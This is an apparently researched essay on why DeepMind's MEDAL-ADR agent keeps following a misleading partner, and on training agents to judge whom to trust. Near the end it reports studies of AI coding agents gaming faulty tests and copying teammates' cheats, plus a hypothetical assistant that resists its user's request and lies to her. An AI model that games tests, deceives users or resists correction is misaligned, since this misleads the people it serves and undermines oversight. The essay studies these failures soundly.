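This neuron gives slight evidence about ability. Penalties weaken its response when the agent is alone but not when the partner is present, so the agent may be able to detect a penalty but treat it differently when it has someone to follow. That would count against the idea that the network simply cannot detect penalties. Other neurons may track penalties even when the partner is present.

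### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of ability would be to retrain MEDAL-ADR briefly with a mixture of good and bad partners. If it soon learned to leave the bad ones and find the order on its own, the failure would clearly be goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. If it needed about as much training as a new network, the ability view would be much more plausible. The new network should already be able to move around the world, because otherwise MEDAL-ADR would have an advantage unrelated to finding the order.

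Researchers could also pair an anti-expert with the agents that learned to experiment. Those agents can find the order, so if they still followed the anti-expert, a lack of ability could not be the reason. If they ignored it, the result would be less informative, because they may have stopped paying attention to partners altogether.

The four-sphere game would suit this test poorly, because a bad partner can do little damage there. A partner that is always wrong can only move back and forth between two spheres, which loses no points after the first wrong move. A partner that made full laps in a wrong order would alternately gain and lose points. A proper test would therefore need agents that can experiment with five spheres.

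Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a test that moves the spheres when the partner leaves. This test would also provide evidence about ability, because the ideal player deduces which spheres are neighbours. An agent that remembers only paths could still repeat a correct route, but it probably could not work out a new order from its penalties.

Another test could be modelled on one that Shah and colleagues ran on CoinRun. They made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggested that it had never been navigating towards the coin. The equivalent test for MEDAL-ADR would replace each penalty in its input with a zero. If the agent followed the anti-expert just as closely as before, that would suggest it makes little use of penalties when a partner is present. If it followed more closely, the penalties must have had some effect.

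Finally, a partner could visit the spheres in the correct order for several laps, switch to a wrong order for one lap, and then disappear. If the agent went back to the correct order, it must have still remembered that order while following its partner on the wrong lap, so a lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the failure. If it repeated the wrong lap, the new order had probably replaced the old one in its memory.

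## Whether training with unreliable partners teaches agents when to copy

When Bhoopchand and colleagues, who developed MEDAL-ADR, reported the problem, they suggested training an agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose aims differ from the agent's. They expected this to teach the agent selective social learning, which means deciding whom to copy, what to learn from them and when to explore alone. They did not run this experiment. Shah and colleagues list the same idea among possible fixes but did not try it on MEDAL-ADR either. The evidence on whether it would work comes from other agents.

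All three explanations of the failure predict that training with varied partners should help. If the agent learned the wrong goal, bad partners would create episodes in which following the partner and following the correct order earn different rewards. If it trusted its partners because they had always been right, bad partners would remove the reason for that trust. If it couldn't find the order by itself, bad partners would make that skill worth learning, although this might take much longer, since DeepMind's solitary agents never learned it.

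### How many misleading episodes are enough

Shah and colleagues tested more varied training on CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They trained new agents with the coin placed at random in the last 20 per cent of the level. At test time, these agents went for the coin wherever it was. Longer episodes worked just as well in their gridworld with monsters. An agent trained for 100 steps per episode instead of 25 had experienced a world without monsters, and it behaved almost identically to one trained for the full 200 steps.

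A little variety in training helped a lot in CoinRun, where the agent can see the coin. But an agent in GoalCycle3D has to infer from penalties that arrive dozens of steps apart whether its partner is reliable.

To measure how much variety their agents needed, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels on which the true and proxy goals required different behaviour in three maze games. In two of the games, agents given ordinary training on a random mix of levels learned the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

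The scoring rules of GoalCycle3D suggest why training with a small share of unreliable partners might fail there too. In an episode of 24 visits, an agent that always follows scores about 24 points with an expert and −22 with an anti-expert. An ideal player that works out the order after three penalties would score about 18 with an anti-expert, or 40 points more. Always following therefore loses an average of 0.4 points per episode if 1 per cent of partners are anti-experts, and 4 points if 10 per cent are. An ideal reasoner could learn when to stop following from the 1 per cent alone, but a network has to learn it from that 0.4-point difference, while scores vary much more from one world to the next.

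Designers can avoid this problem by choosing training tasks according to regret, which is the best possible score on a task minus the agent's score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that store a set of levels, estimate the agent's regret on each and keep returning to those where it is highest. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible average score on any mix of the available levels. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained with each of these methods learned the right goal when only 1 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals, but agents trained in the ordinary way did not.

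An agent that always follows would have a regret of about 40 points with an anti-expert and almost none with an expert, so a regret-based curriculum should keep bringing the anti-expert back, provided the designers had put one in the pool. In the maze games, every regret-based method struggled more as the revealing levels became rarer. The most flexible method could start with none, but only when its random edits to levels could create some.

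The methods also need a good estimate of the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, a method that estimated this score from the agent's own best past result did worse than ordinary training. This should be less of a problem in GoalCycle3D, where the program stores the correct order and an expert bot can supply a reference score. The theorem needs a small adjustment there, because the order is hidden from the agent and even the best policy has some regret.

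MEDAL-ADR's curriculum would also have to change. It widened the range of tasks when the cultural transmission score was high, and that score divides the agent's gain by the partner's points. If an agent copies an anti-expert perfectly, both finish with about −22 points, so the cultural transmission score is a perfect 1. Dividing by a correct expert's points instead would give about −0.9, and the curriculum would move away from bad partners entirely. It also moves away from tasks that the agent can partly solve alone, although an agent that has left a bad partner needs to be able to work alone.

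### Agents trained with imperfect demonstrators

The closest work to the proposed experiment is *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Edward Hughes, who helped develop MEDAL-ADR. The researchers wanted agents that could learn from a predecessor and then improve on it, over several generations. An agent that copied everything would never improve on its predecessor, so they deliberately trained with a demonstrator that made mistakes.

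One of their tasks, Goal Sequence, is similar to GoalCycle3D but smaller. The agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid, sees only the 3 × 3 patch in front of it, and has to visit three types of goal in a hidden sequence. It gains 1 point for a correct goal and loses 1 for a wrong one. Each episode has four 30-step trials with the same sequence, and the agent's memory carries over between trials. Like MEDAL-ADR, the agent receives its own reward as an input.

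The researchers call the demonstrator an oracle. It knows the sequence, but they corrupt that knowledge by an adjustable amount, so it walks purposefully to some wrong goals. The noisy bot in DeepMind's earlier test instead aimed for the right sphere but moved clumsily. The agent can see the oracle at every step of the first trial, two-thirds of steps on average in the second, one-third in the third, and none in the last.

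Cook and colleagues varied the oracle's accuracy most thoroughly in a simpler task, guessing the next digit of a hidden sequence. After training, they replaced the oracle with the agents of the previous generation. The agents outperformed both solitary learners with the same total experience and the noisy oracles they had trained with. Agents trained with oracles that were too accurate did worse, which Cook and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on others, while those trained with oracles that were too random never learned to use others at all.

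In Goal Sequence, the most effective oracles were more accurate, though still imperfect. The researchers think this is because finding and following another player is harder to learn than reading its guesses. Even these agents usually scored slightly lower in the last trial or two, when they were mostly alone, so some over-reliance remained.

This is good evidence that a faultless demonstrator can make an agent too dependent, and that a moderately faulty one helps. It is weaker evidence about anti-experts, because Cook and colleagues never tested one. Their agents also had help deciding whom to copy. In Goal Sequence, the researchers picked the best member of each generation for the next generation to watch, and in the digit task, the agents saw the whole previous generation, sorted by performance.

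Training with a noisy partner may not be enough to teach an agent to stop following it. If a partner in GoalCycle3D enters the correct next sphere with probability p, a follower earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per sphere. Following a partner that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore still earns 0.6 points per sphere. An agent that can also experiment would earn more by correcting the partner's mistakes, but one that can't would do best to follow throughout, as MEDAL-ADR does.

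Ndousse and colleagues had also trained learners alongside imperfect experts. These learners scored higher than agents trained alone, but only one training run in five produced a learner that beat the experts. This happened more often with near-optimal experts. The researchers also ran a separate test in an unfamiliar maze that contained, in addition to the experts, two players that moved at random. Their agents still outperformed the comparison agents.

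Ignoring a random walker is much easier than ignoring an anti-expert, since a random walker doesn't lead anywhere. The learners in Ndousse and colleagues' study had also trained in a world where a player's colour showed how well it was doing. The researchers left two topics to future work, experts with different goals and how to judge others without such a cue.

### What a learner can use to judge a partner

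Research on how people and animals copy selectively shows what information they need to do it. Cook and colleagues cite a computer tournament that Rendell and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2010. Entrants submitted strategies for a game with many possible behaviours of unknown and changing value, in which a player could try something new, observe others or use what it already knew. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing. Copying worked because players usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so they had already filtered out the bad ones. An anti-expert performs bad behaviours instead, and an agent that had learned to copy in a world like the tournament's would have no defence against it.

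Cook and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Poulin-Dubois and Brosseau-Liard on selective learning in young children. In a typical experiment, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another misnames them, for example by calling a ball a shoe. When the two adults give different names for an unfamiliar object, preschool children tend to believe the one who was right before. They can tell who was right because they already know what a ball is. MEDAL-ADR has no information about the order at the start of an episode, so it can check a partner only by what happens to its own score.

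In *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) built a learner for a similar problem. It repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and sees other players' choices but not their rewards. It estimates each player's policy and compares that policy with its own experience of the options' rewards. The researchers prove that the learner converges on the best policy, and in their experiments it identified the useful players even when others were random or suboptimal.

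Mirzaei and colleagues note that the learner at first has too little experience of its own to judge anyone. Their method therefore also considers how consistent a player's choices are, on the reasonable assumption that a player who has settled on a choice may know something. An anti-expert would do well by that measure, since it can repeat the same route lap after lap. The learner would have to discover from its own rewards that the anti-expert was misleading it. Mirzaei and colleagues also designed this way of judging others by hand, whereas DeepMind's team hopes that an agent would learn one from varied partners.

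A partner that is reliably wrong is informative, and Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make use of that. They study systems that learn a reward function from experts who compare pairs of behaviours. Their model says that expert k prefers behaviour i to behaviour j with probability

σ(αₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)),

where R is the learned reward, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and αₖ is the system's trust in that expert. A positive αₖ means that the system believes the expert, a value near zero means that it ignores the expert, and a negative one means that it takes the opposite of what the expert says. The method learned to value the right behaviours in about 99 per cent of synthetic settings in which reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It needs that majority because reversing the sign of R and of every αₖ leaves all the predictions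 unchanged.

MEDAL-ADR wouldn't need a majority of good partners, because its own reward shows whether a partner is leading it correctly. But doing the opposite of a bad partner would help it less than reversing a wrong preference between two behaviours. Reversing the preference gives the right answer, while ruling out a wrong sphere still leaves three others to choose from.

### Language models that train with a good and a bad peer

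Some of the most direct tests of learning whom to trust use language models. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer mathematics and programming questions after seeing two peers' answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, both on the current question and in a record of five earlier rounds, so bad partners were as common as good ones.

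One of the models scored 73.0 per cent on the mathematics questions when it saw only the peers' final answers, but 5.4 per cent when the researchers made both peers wrong. A copy trained without peers scored 64.9 per cent, so a model of this size could answer most of the questions unaided. When the model also saw the peers' reasoning, its accuracy rose to 86.5 per cent with one good peer but still fell to 48.7 per cent with two bad ones. Accuracy also collapsed for the other model and on the programming questions.

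Every training example paired a bad peer with a good one, and the models learned to choose between peers but not to reject both. An agent trained in GoalCycle3D with an expert and an anti-expert together might learn the same thing. It might then follow a lone anti-expert as faithfully as MEDAL-ADR does.

Zhou and colleagues also swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. Accuracy fell only from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent. They conclude that the models were mostly judging the current answers and had learned little from the peers' records. To change this, they split the task in two. The model first reads only the record and is rewarded for naming the more reliable peer. It then uses that judgement to answer the question. With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed one with 30 billion that ignored the record.

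The better a model learns which peers to trust, the more its performance suffers when a trusted peer goes wrong. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a model that really relied on track records should do much worse when the reliable and unreliable peers swap roles.

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) report a similar trade-off in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*. They trained models on quiz questions with a balanced mix of peers that had agreed and disagreed with the model in earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning with these peers gave the best overall performance of the methods they tried, but left the models less robust to social influence than before training. Language models answering questions are very different from an avatar following a bot, so neither study predicts what MEDAL-ADR would do. But both show that training with unreliable partners can raise a model's score without teaching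 it to resist bad partners.

### Partners that the training left out

Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty with varied training is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment. Even the five-sphere game has several kinds of wrong partner. Suppose a partner confidently follows one of the 12 possible orders, and the agent follows the partner perfectly. The scoring rules give these results for each lap after the first.

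| Partner's order | Number of such orders | Follower's points per lap | Longest run of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +5 | 0 |
| Correct except that two adjacent spheres are swapped | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| Only two of the five steps correct | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| No step correct (the anti-expert's star) | 1 | −5 | Unbroken |

An agent that trained with experts and anti-experts could do very well by leaving any partner after losing three points in a row by following it. Under that rule, it would never leave a partner that followed one of the ten wrong orders other than the star. With five of those orders, it would even make a small net gain on each lap, but miss most of the points it could have earned. Training with experts that have different aims, as the developers propose, would cover these cases if the experts' orders were drawn at random. However, only one in 11 wrong orders would then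 be the star, so the agent would seldom meet the most damaging partner.

Partners that change during an episode are a separate problem. If every partner in training is either always right or always wrong, an ideal reasoner can rule out the second kind as soon as a partner leads the agent to a second rewarded sphere. If that partner later starts misleading the agent, the reasoner has no grounds for suspecting it, however many penalties follow. In DeepMind's single episode with a partner that changed in this way, the agent kept following it, and adding anti-experts, which are always wrong, to the training might not have changed that. The training would need partners that become misleading after one lap, after three laps and so on. Even then, an agent might learn to expect the change only at the points where it had occurred in training.

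An agent that meets too many bad partners in training may stop listening to good ones. If a share α of partners are anti-experts, an agent that follows everyone earns about 24 − 46α points per episode, which falls to zero when just over half of them are bad. A skilled agent would still gain by testing each partner for a few spheres, because it would lose a point or two with a bad partner before leaving and gain more than 20 with a good one. An untrained agent has to learn to follow before it can learn when to stop, and at that stage following must earn points on average. This fits the finding by Cook and colleagues that agents with very random oracles never learned to use others, and it suggests introducing bad partners only after the agent has learned to follow.

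Agents can ignore good partners even when there are no bad ones. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents that trained beside a competent expert did about as well when they couldn't see it, and their cultural transmission scores were indistinguishable from zero. DeepMind's own agents in the small four-sphere world stopped needing the expert once they could find the order themselves. Such an agent would probably lose little to an anti-expert, but it would no longer be learning from others, which was the purpose of the project. A test of the developers' proposal would therefore have to measure both how much the agent gains from a good partner and how much it loses to a bad one.

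## What the case suggests for agents trained alongside humans

DeepMind's team wanted an agent that could learn from people, but it trained MEDAL-ADR only with bots and brought people in for testing. Live players could not have kept up with the number of tests the team ran during training, so a team member who knew the correct order recorded themselves playing each test task alone. The researchers replayed these recordings as the agent's partner, which they call a "human proxy". They switched off its collisions so that the agent couldn't knock it off course.

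The recorded human player took near-optimal routes, but needed a few seconds to get oriented and varied the path from lap to lap. The agent followed these recordings well and could continue after they ended. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that data from one player on their own team cannot support statistical claims about people in general.

In both *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* and its journal version, every wrong demonstration comes from a scripted bot. MEDAL-ADR would probably follow a mistaken person too, since its sensors don't distinguish a person's avatar from a bot's, but this is a guess.

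A recording also can't react. A live player who went to the wrong spheres would see both players' scores falling and could try another order. The tests with recordings show that the agent can learn from a person's movements, but not what happens when the two respond to each other.

### When the human is always right

Bhoopchand and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that should adapt if "a new chef turns up with different skills". Suppose that developers reward such a robot for good meals, but train it only with chefs who never make mistakes. The robot might learn to make good meals, or it might learn to do whatever the chef does. It would earn the same reward either way, so the developers would discover which it had learned only when a new chef made a mistake, such as using salt instead of sugar.

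If the human is right throughout training, an agent could learn from the reward either to achieve what the human wants or to do what the human does. MEDAL-ADR's reward had the same ambiguity.

Adding fallible humans to the training helps only if their judgement doesn't determine the reward. In GoalCycle3D, the program deducts a point when the agent visits a sphere out of order, whatever the partner does. In a kitchen, the chef who demonstrates a task to a robot may also grade the robot's work. A chef who wrongly believes that pink chicken is safe will serve it and approve when the robot does the same. The robot would then be learning from a flawed reward, and adding more chefs with the same belief would only reinforce the error.

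### Treating human behaviour as evidence

A different approach is to give the robot the human's goal as its objective, without telling it what that goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model of this kind, now often called an assistance game. In the paper's example, a robot could infer from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee. It should then help them get coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

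The game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

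Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker and some hidden information, so the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. The human's past actions matter only for what they reveal about θ, so the robot has no separate reason to copy them.

They also show that an expert who simply does the job well is not always the best teacher. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The table shows the results for θ = 0.52, assuming the robot starts out considering all values from 0 to 1 equally likely and expects the human to make whatever is worth most.

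| Human makes | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

Two paperclips are worth slightly more than one of each, so an expert working alone would make two paperclips. If the human did the same, the robot would overestimate how much the human prefers paperclips. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 points and gains more than 3 overall. People may therefore demonstrate a task differently from the best way to do it, and a robot that copied every detail would miss what the demonstration was meant to show.

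In GoalCycle3D, θ would be the hidden order of the spheres. The partner's route and the agent's own penalties would both be evidence about that order. But an agent designed this way could still follow an anti-expert if its model of the partner didn't allow for the partner being wrong.

This is an instance of a more general weakness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions, the probabilities the robot initially assigns to them. The designers also have to specify how the human behaves. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues relaxed the original assumption that the human is rational and found a much faster way to solve these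 games, but their method still needs a model of how people make mistakes.

### Obeying an imperfect human

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what a robot should do when the human gives orders and is sometimes wrong. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The two share a reward, but only the human knows θ, and the robot learns about it from the orders. The human chooses each order a with a probability proportional to

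exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β),

where Q is the value of the action and β measures how erratic the human is. In most of their simulations β is 2. A human like this, choosing between two actions whose values differ by 2 points, would order the better one about 73 per cent of the time.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)],

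the average reward it gains by using its own judgement. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so a robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With an imperfect human, the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate θ and then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. As the estimate improves, the robot comes to follow only the orders that really are the best available.

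MEDAL-ADR's partner was never wrong during training, which is almost exactly the condition that makes blind obedience optimal. The comparison is imperfect because MEDAL-ADR watched demonstrations instead of receiving orders, and it could see its own reward, which the robot in this model cannot. These differences make its continued imitation of the anti-expert harder to justify.

The argument for disobedience depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues tested this by varying the number of features in the robot's model, where a feature is a property of an action that might matter to the human. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some would have done better to obey every order.

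Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, then checks, for each order separately, whether any θ (the human's preferences) in its model would make that order sensible. A good model should nearly always contain one, so if the check often fails, the robot should distrust its own judgement and keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

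This matters for the proposal to make MEDAL-ADR more independent. An agent that can't work out the order alone is in a similar position to a robot with missing features. If it left a correct partner after a couple of accidental penalties, it would lose its best source of information, with no replacement.

### Language models that follow users and teammates

Language models also go along with people's mistakes, though sometimes because their training rewarded it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, notes that developers train models to produce work that human evaluators prefer, and that models tend to agree with users' views as a result, a tendency for which Vaid cites a 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. If evaluators gave higher marks to answers that shared their false beliefs, the training rewarded agreement itself, which is a flaw in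 the reward. MEDAL-ADR, by contrast, never earned a point for following its partner to a wrong sphere.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have contained too few harmful questions to teach it when to refuse. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues therefore list the case only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. The same doubt applies to a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user, unless researchers can see how evaluators scored similar answers in training.

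A clearer parallel is an experiment that Shah and colleagues ran with DeepMind's language model Gopher. They prompted it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for the values of any unknown variables. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. When given 6 + 2, which has none, the model replied, "What's 6?" Nobody had rewarded it for unnecessary questions, but the user supplied values in all ten examples, so they were consistent with always asking first as well as with asking only when needed.

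Research on language models has probably come closest to the anti-expert test in the 2026 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which one of two peers was always right during training.

Vaid studied how cheating spreads among AI coding agents. He gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

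Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among the agents in teams, 94 per cent cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work.

The cheating also spread when the code was unlabelled. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

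Like MEDAL-ADR, these agents followed another agent's example despite having information that should have stopped them. But the cheat passed the tests, whereas following the anti-expert lost MEDAL-ADR points at almost every sphere. Some of the agents also seem to have responded more to the prospect of acceptance than to their teammates. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, but showed them no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

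Another comparison suggests that the source of a cheat mattered only a little. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. The record seems to have mattered mainly because it gave agents a working method and a sign that the system would permit it.

Vaid used released models without training them further, so nothing in the experiments rewarded copying. The models' earlier training may have done so indirectly, by rewarding code that passed tests regardless of how it passed. The experiments can't show whether the copying came from that or from a general habit of following examples. The models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

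In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues deliberately used a flawed reward. They trained four small open models on 1,461 difficult programming tasks and rewarded them for passing tests they could cheat. A stricter set of tests checked for cheating but did not affect the reward. An agent that learns to cheat in this way is an example of specification gaming, because it does what its training rewarded. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating could pass from one agent to another. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats in their study far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the good result for Opus 5.5 may not hold in other settings.

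### Copying a person and accepting a correction

An agent that stops following its human partner whenever the two disagree would be harder to correct, and the agent may be the one that is wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, gives priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, on the grounds that present models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

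An agent could accept a person's corrections without copying the person's mistakes, so people don't have to tolerate MEDAL-ADR's failure in order to control an agent. For example, a kitchen robot should not put salt in a cake because the chef did so by mistake. But if the chef tells the robot to stop, it should stop, even if it is sure that the cake is fine.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows this kind of independence. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that Claude may decline all or part of a task if it says so openly, and should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Openly refusing to repeat a user's mistake does not prevent anyone from stopping or retraining the assistant.

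A system that readily copies people may also be bad at accepting corrections. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to organise Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks it to arrange a video call. Because the assistant has learned to book restaurants, it resists her request and tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

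That example is invented, but Vaid's results are consistent with it. The agents were much easier to lead into cheating than out of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled as rejected. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the record had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it had already been accepted.

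In GoalCycle3D the partner cannot tell the agent to stop. It can correct the agent only by moving differently, so the agent cannot distinguish a demonstration from a correction. If a person led the agent round a wrong lap, noticed the falling scores and switched to the correct order, an agent that copies its partner's latest route would benefit. An agent that had learned to stop following its partner permanently after three penalties would miss the change and have to find the order alone. None of the four episodes in the preprint has a partner that starts with the wrong order and then switches to the correct one, so a test of more independent agents should include such a partner.

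Shah and colleagues suggest building systems that keep track of several goals consistent with their training and defer to humans when those goals recommend different actions. For MEDAL-ADR, "follow the partner" and "visit in the correct order" would recommend different actions after the first few penalties, and the agent could stop and ask. A partner who had made a slip could then correct it, but one who was sincerely mistaken would give the same wrong answer again. Shah and colleagues warn that such a system may be too cautious if it acts only when all the candidate goals recommend the same action. If it averages over the candidates instead, its behavior depends heavily on how likely it considers each one at the start.

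Training an agent to accept corrections also has the problem that MEDAL-ADR illustrates. If every correction in training is right, and the agent can see that, then "accept corrections" and "do what I judge best" earn the same reward. The developers would not know which the agent had learned until someone tried to stop it when it was confident that it should continue. To separate the two, training would have to include cases in which the agent thinks it should continue, and reward it for stopping anyway. In some of those cases the agent would be right, and stopping would make the result worse.
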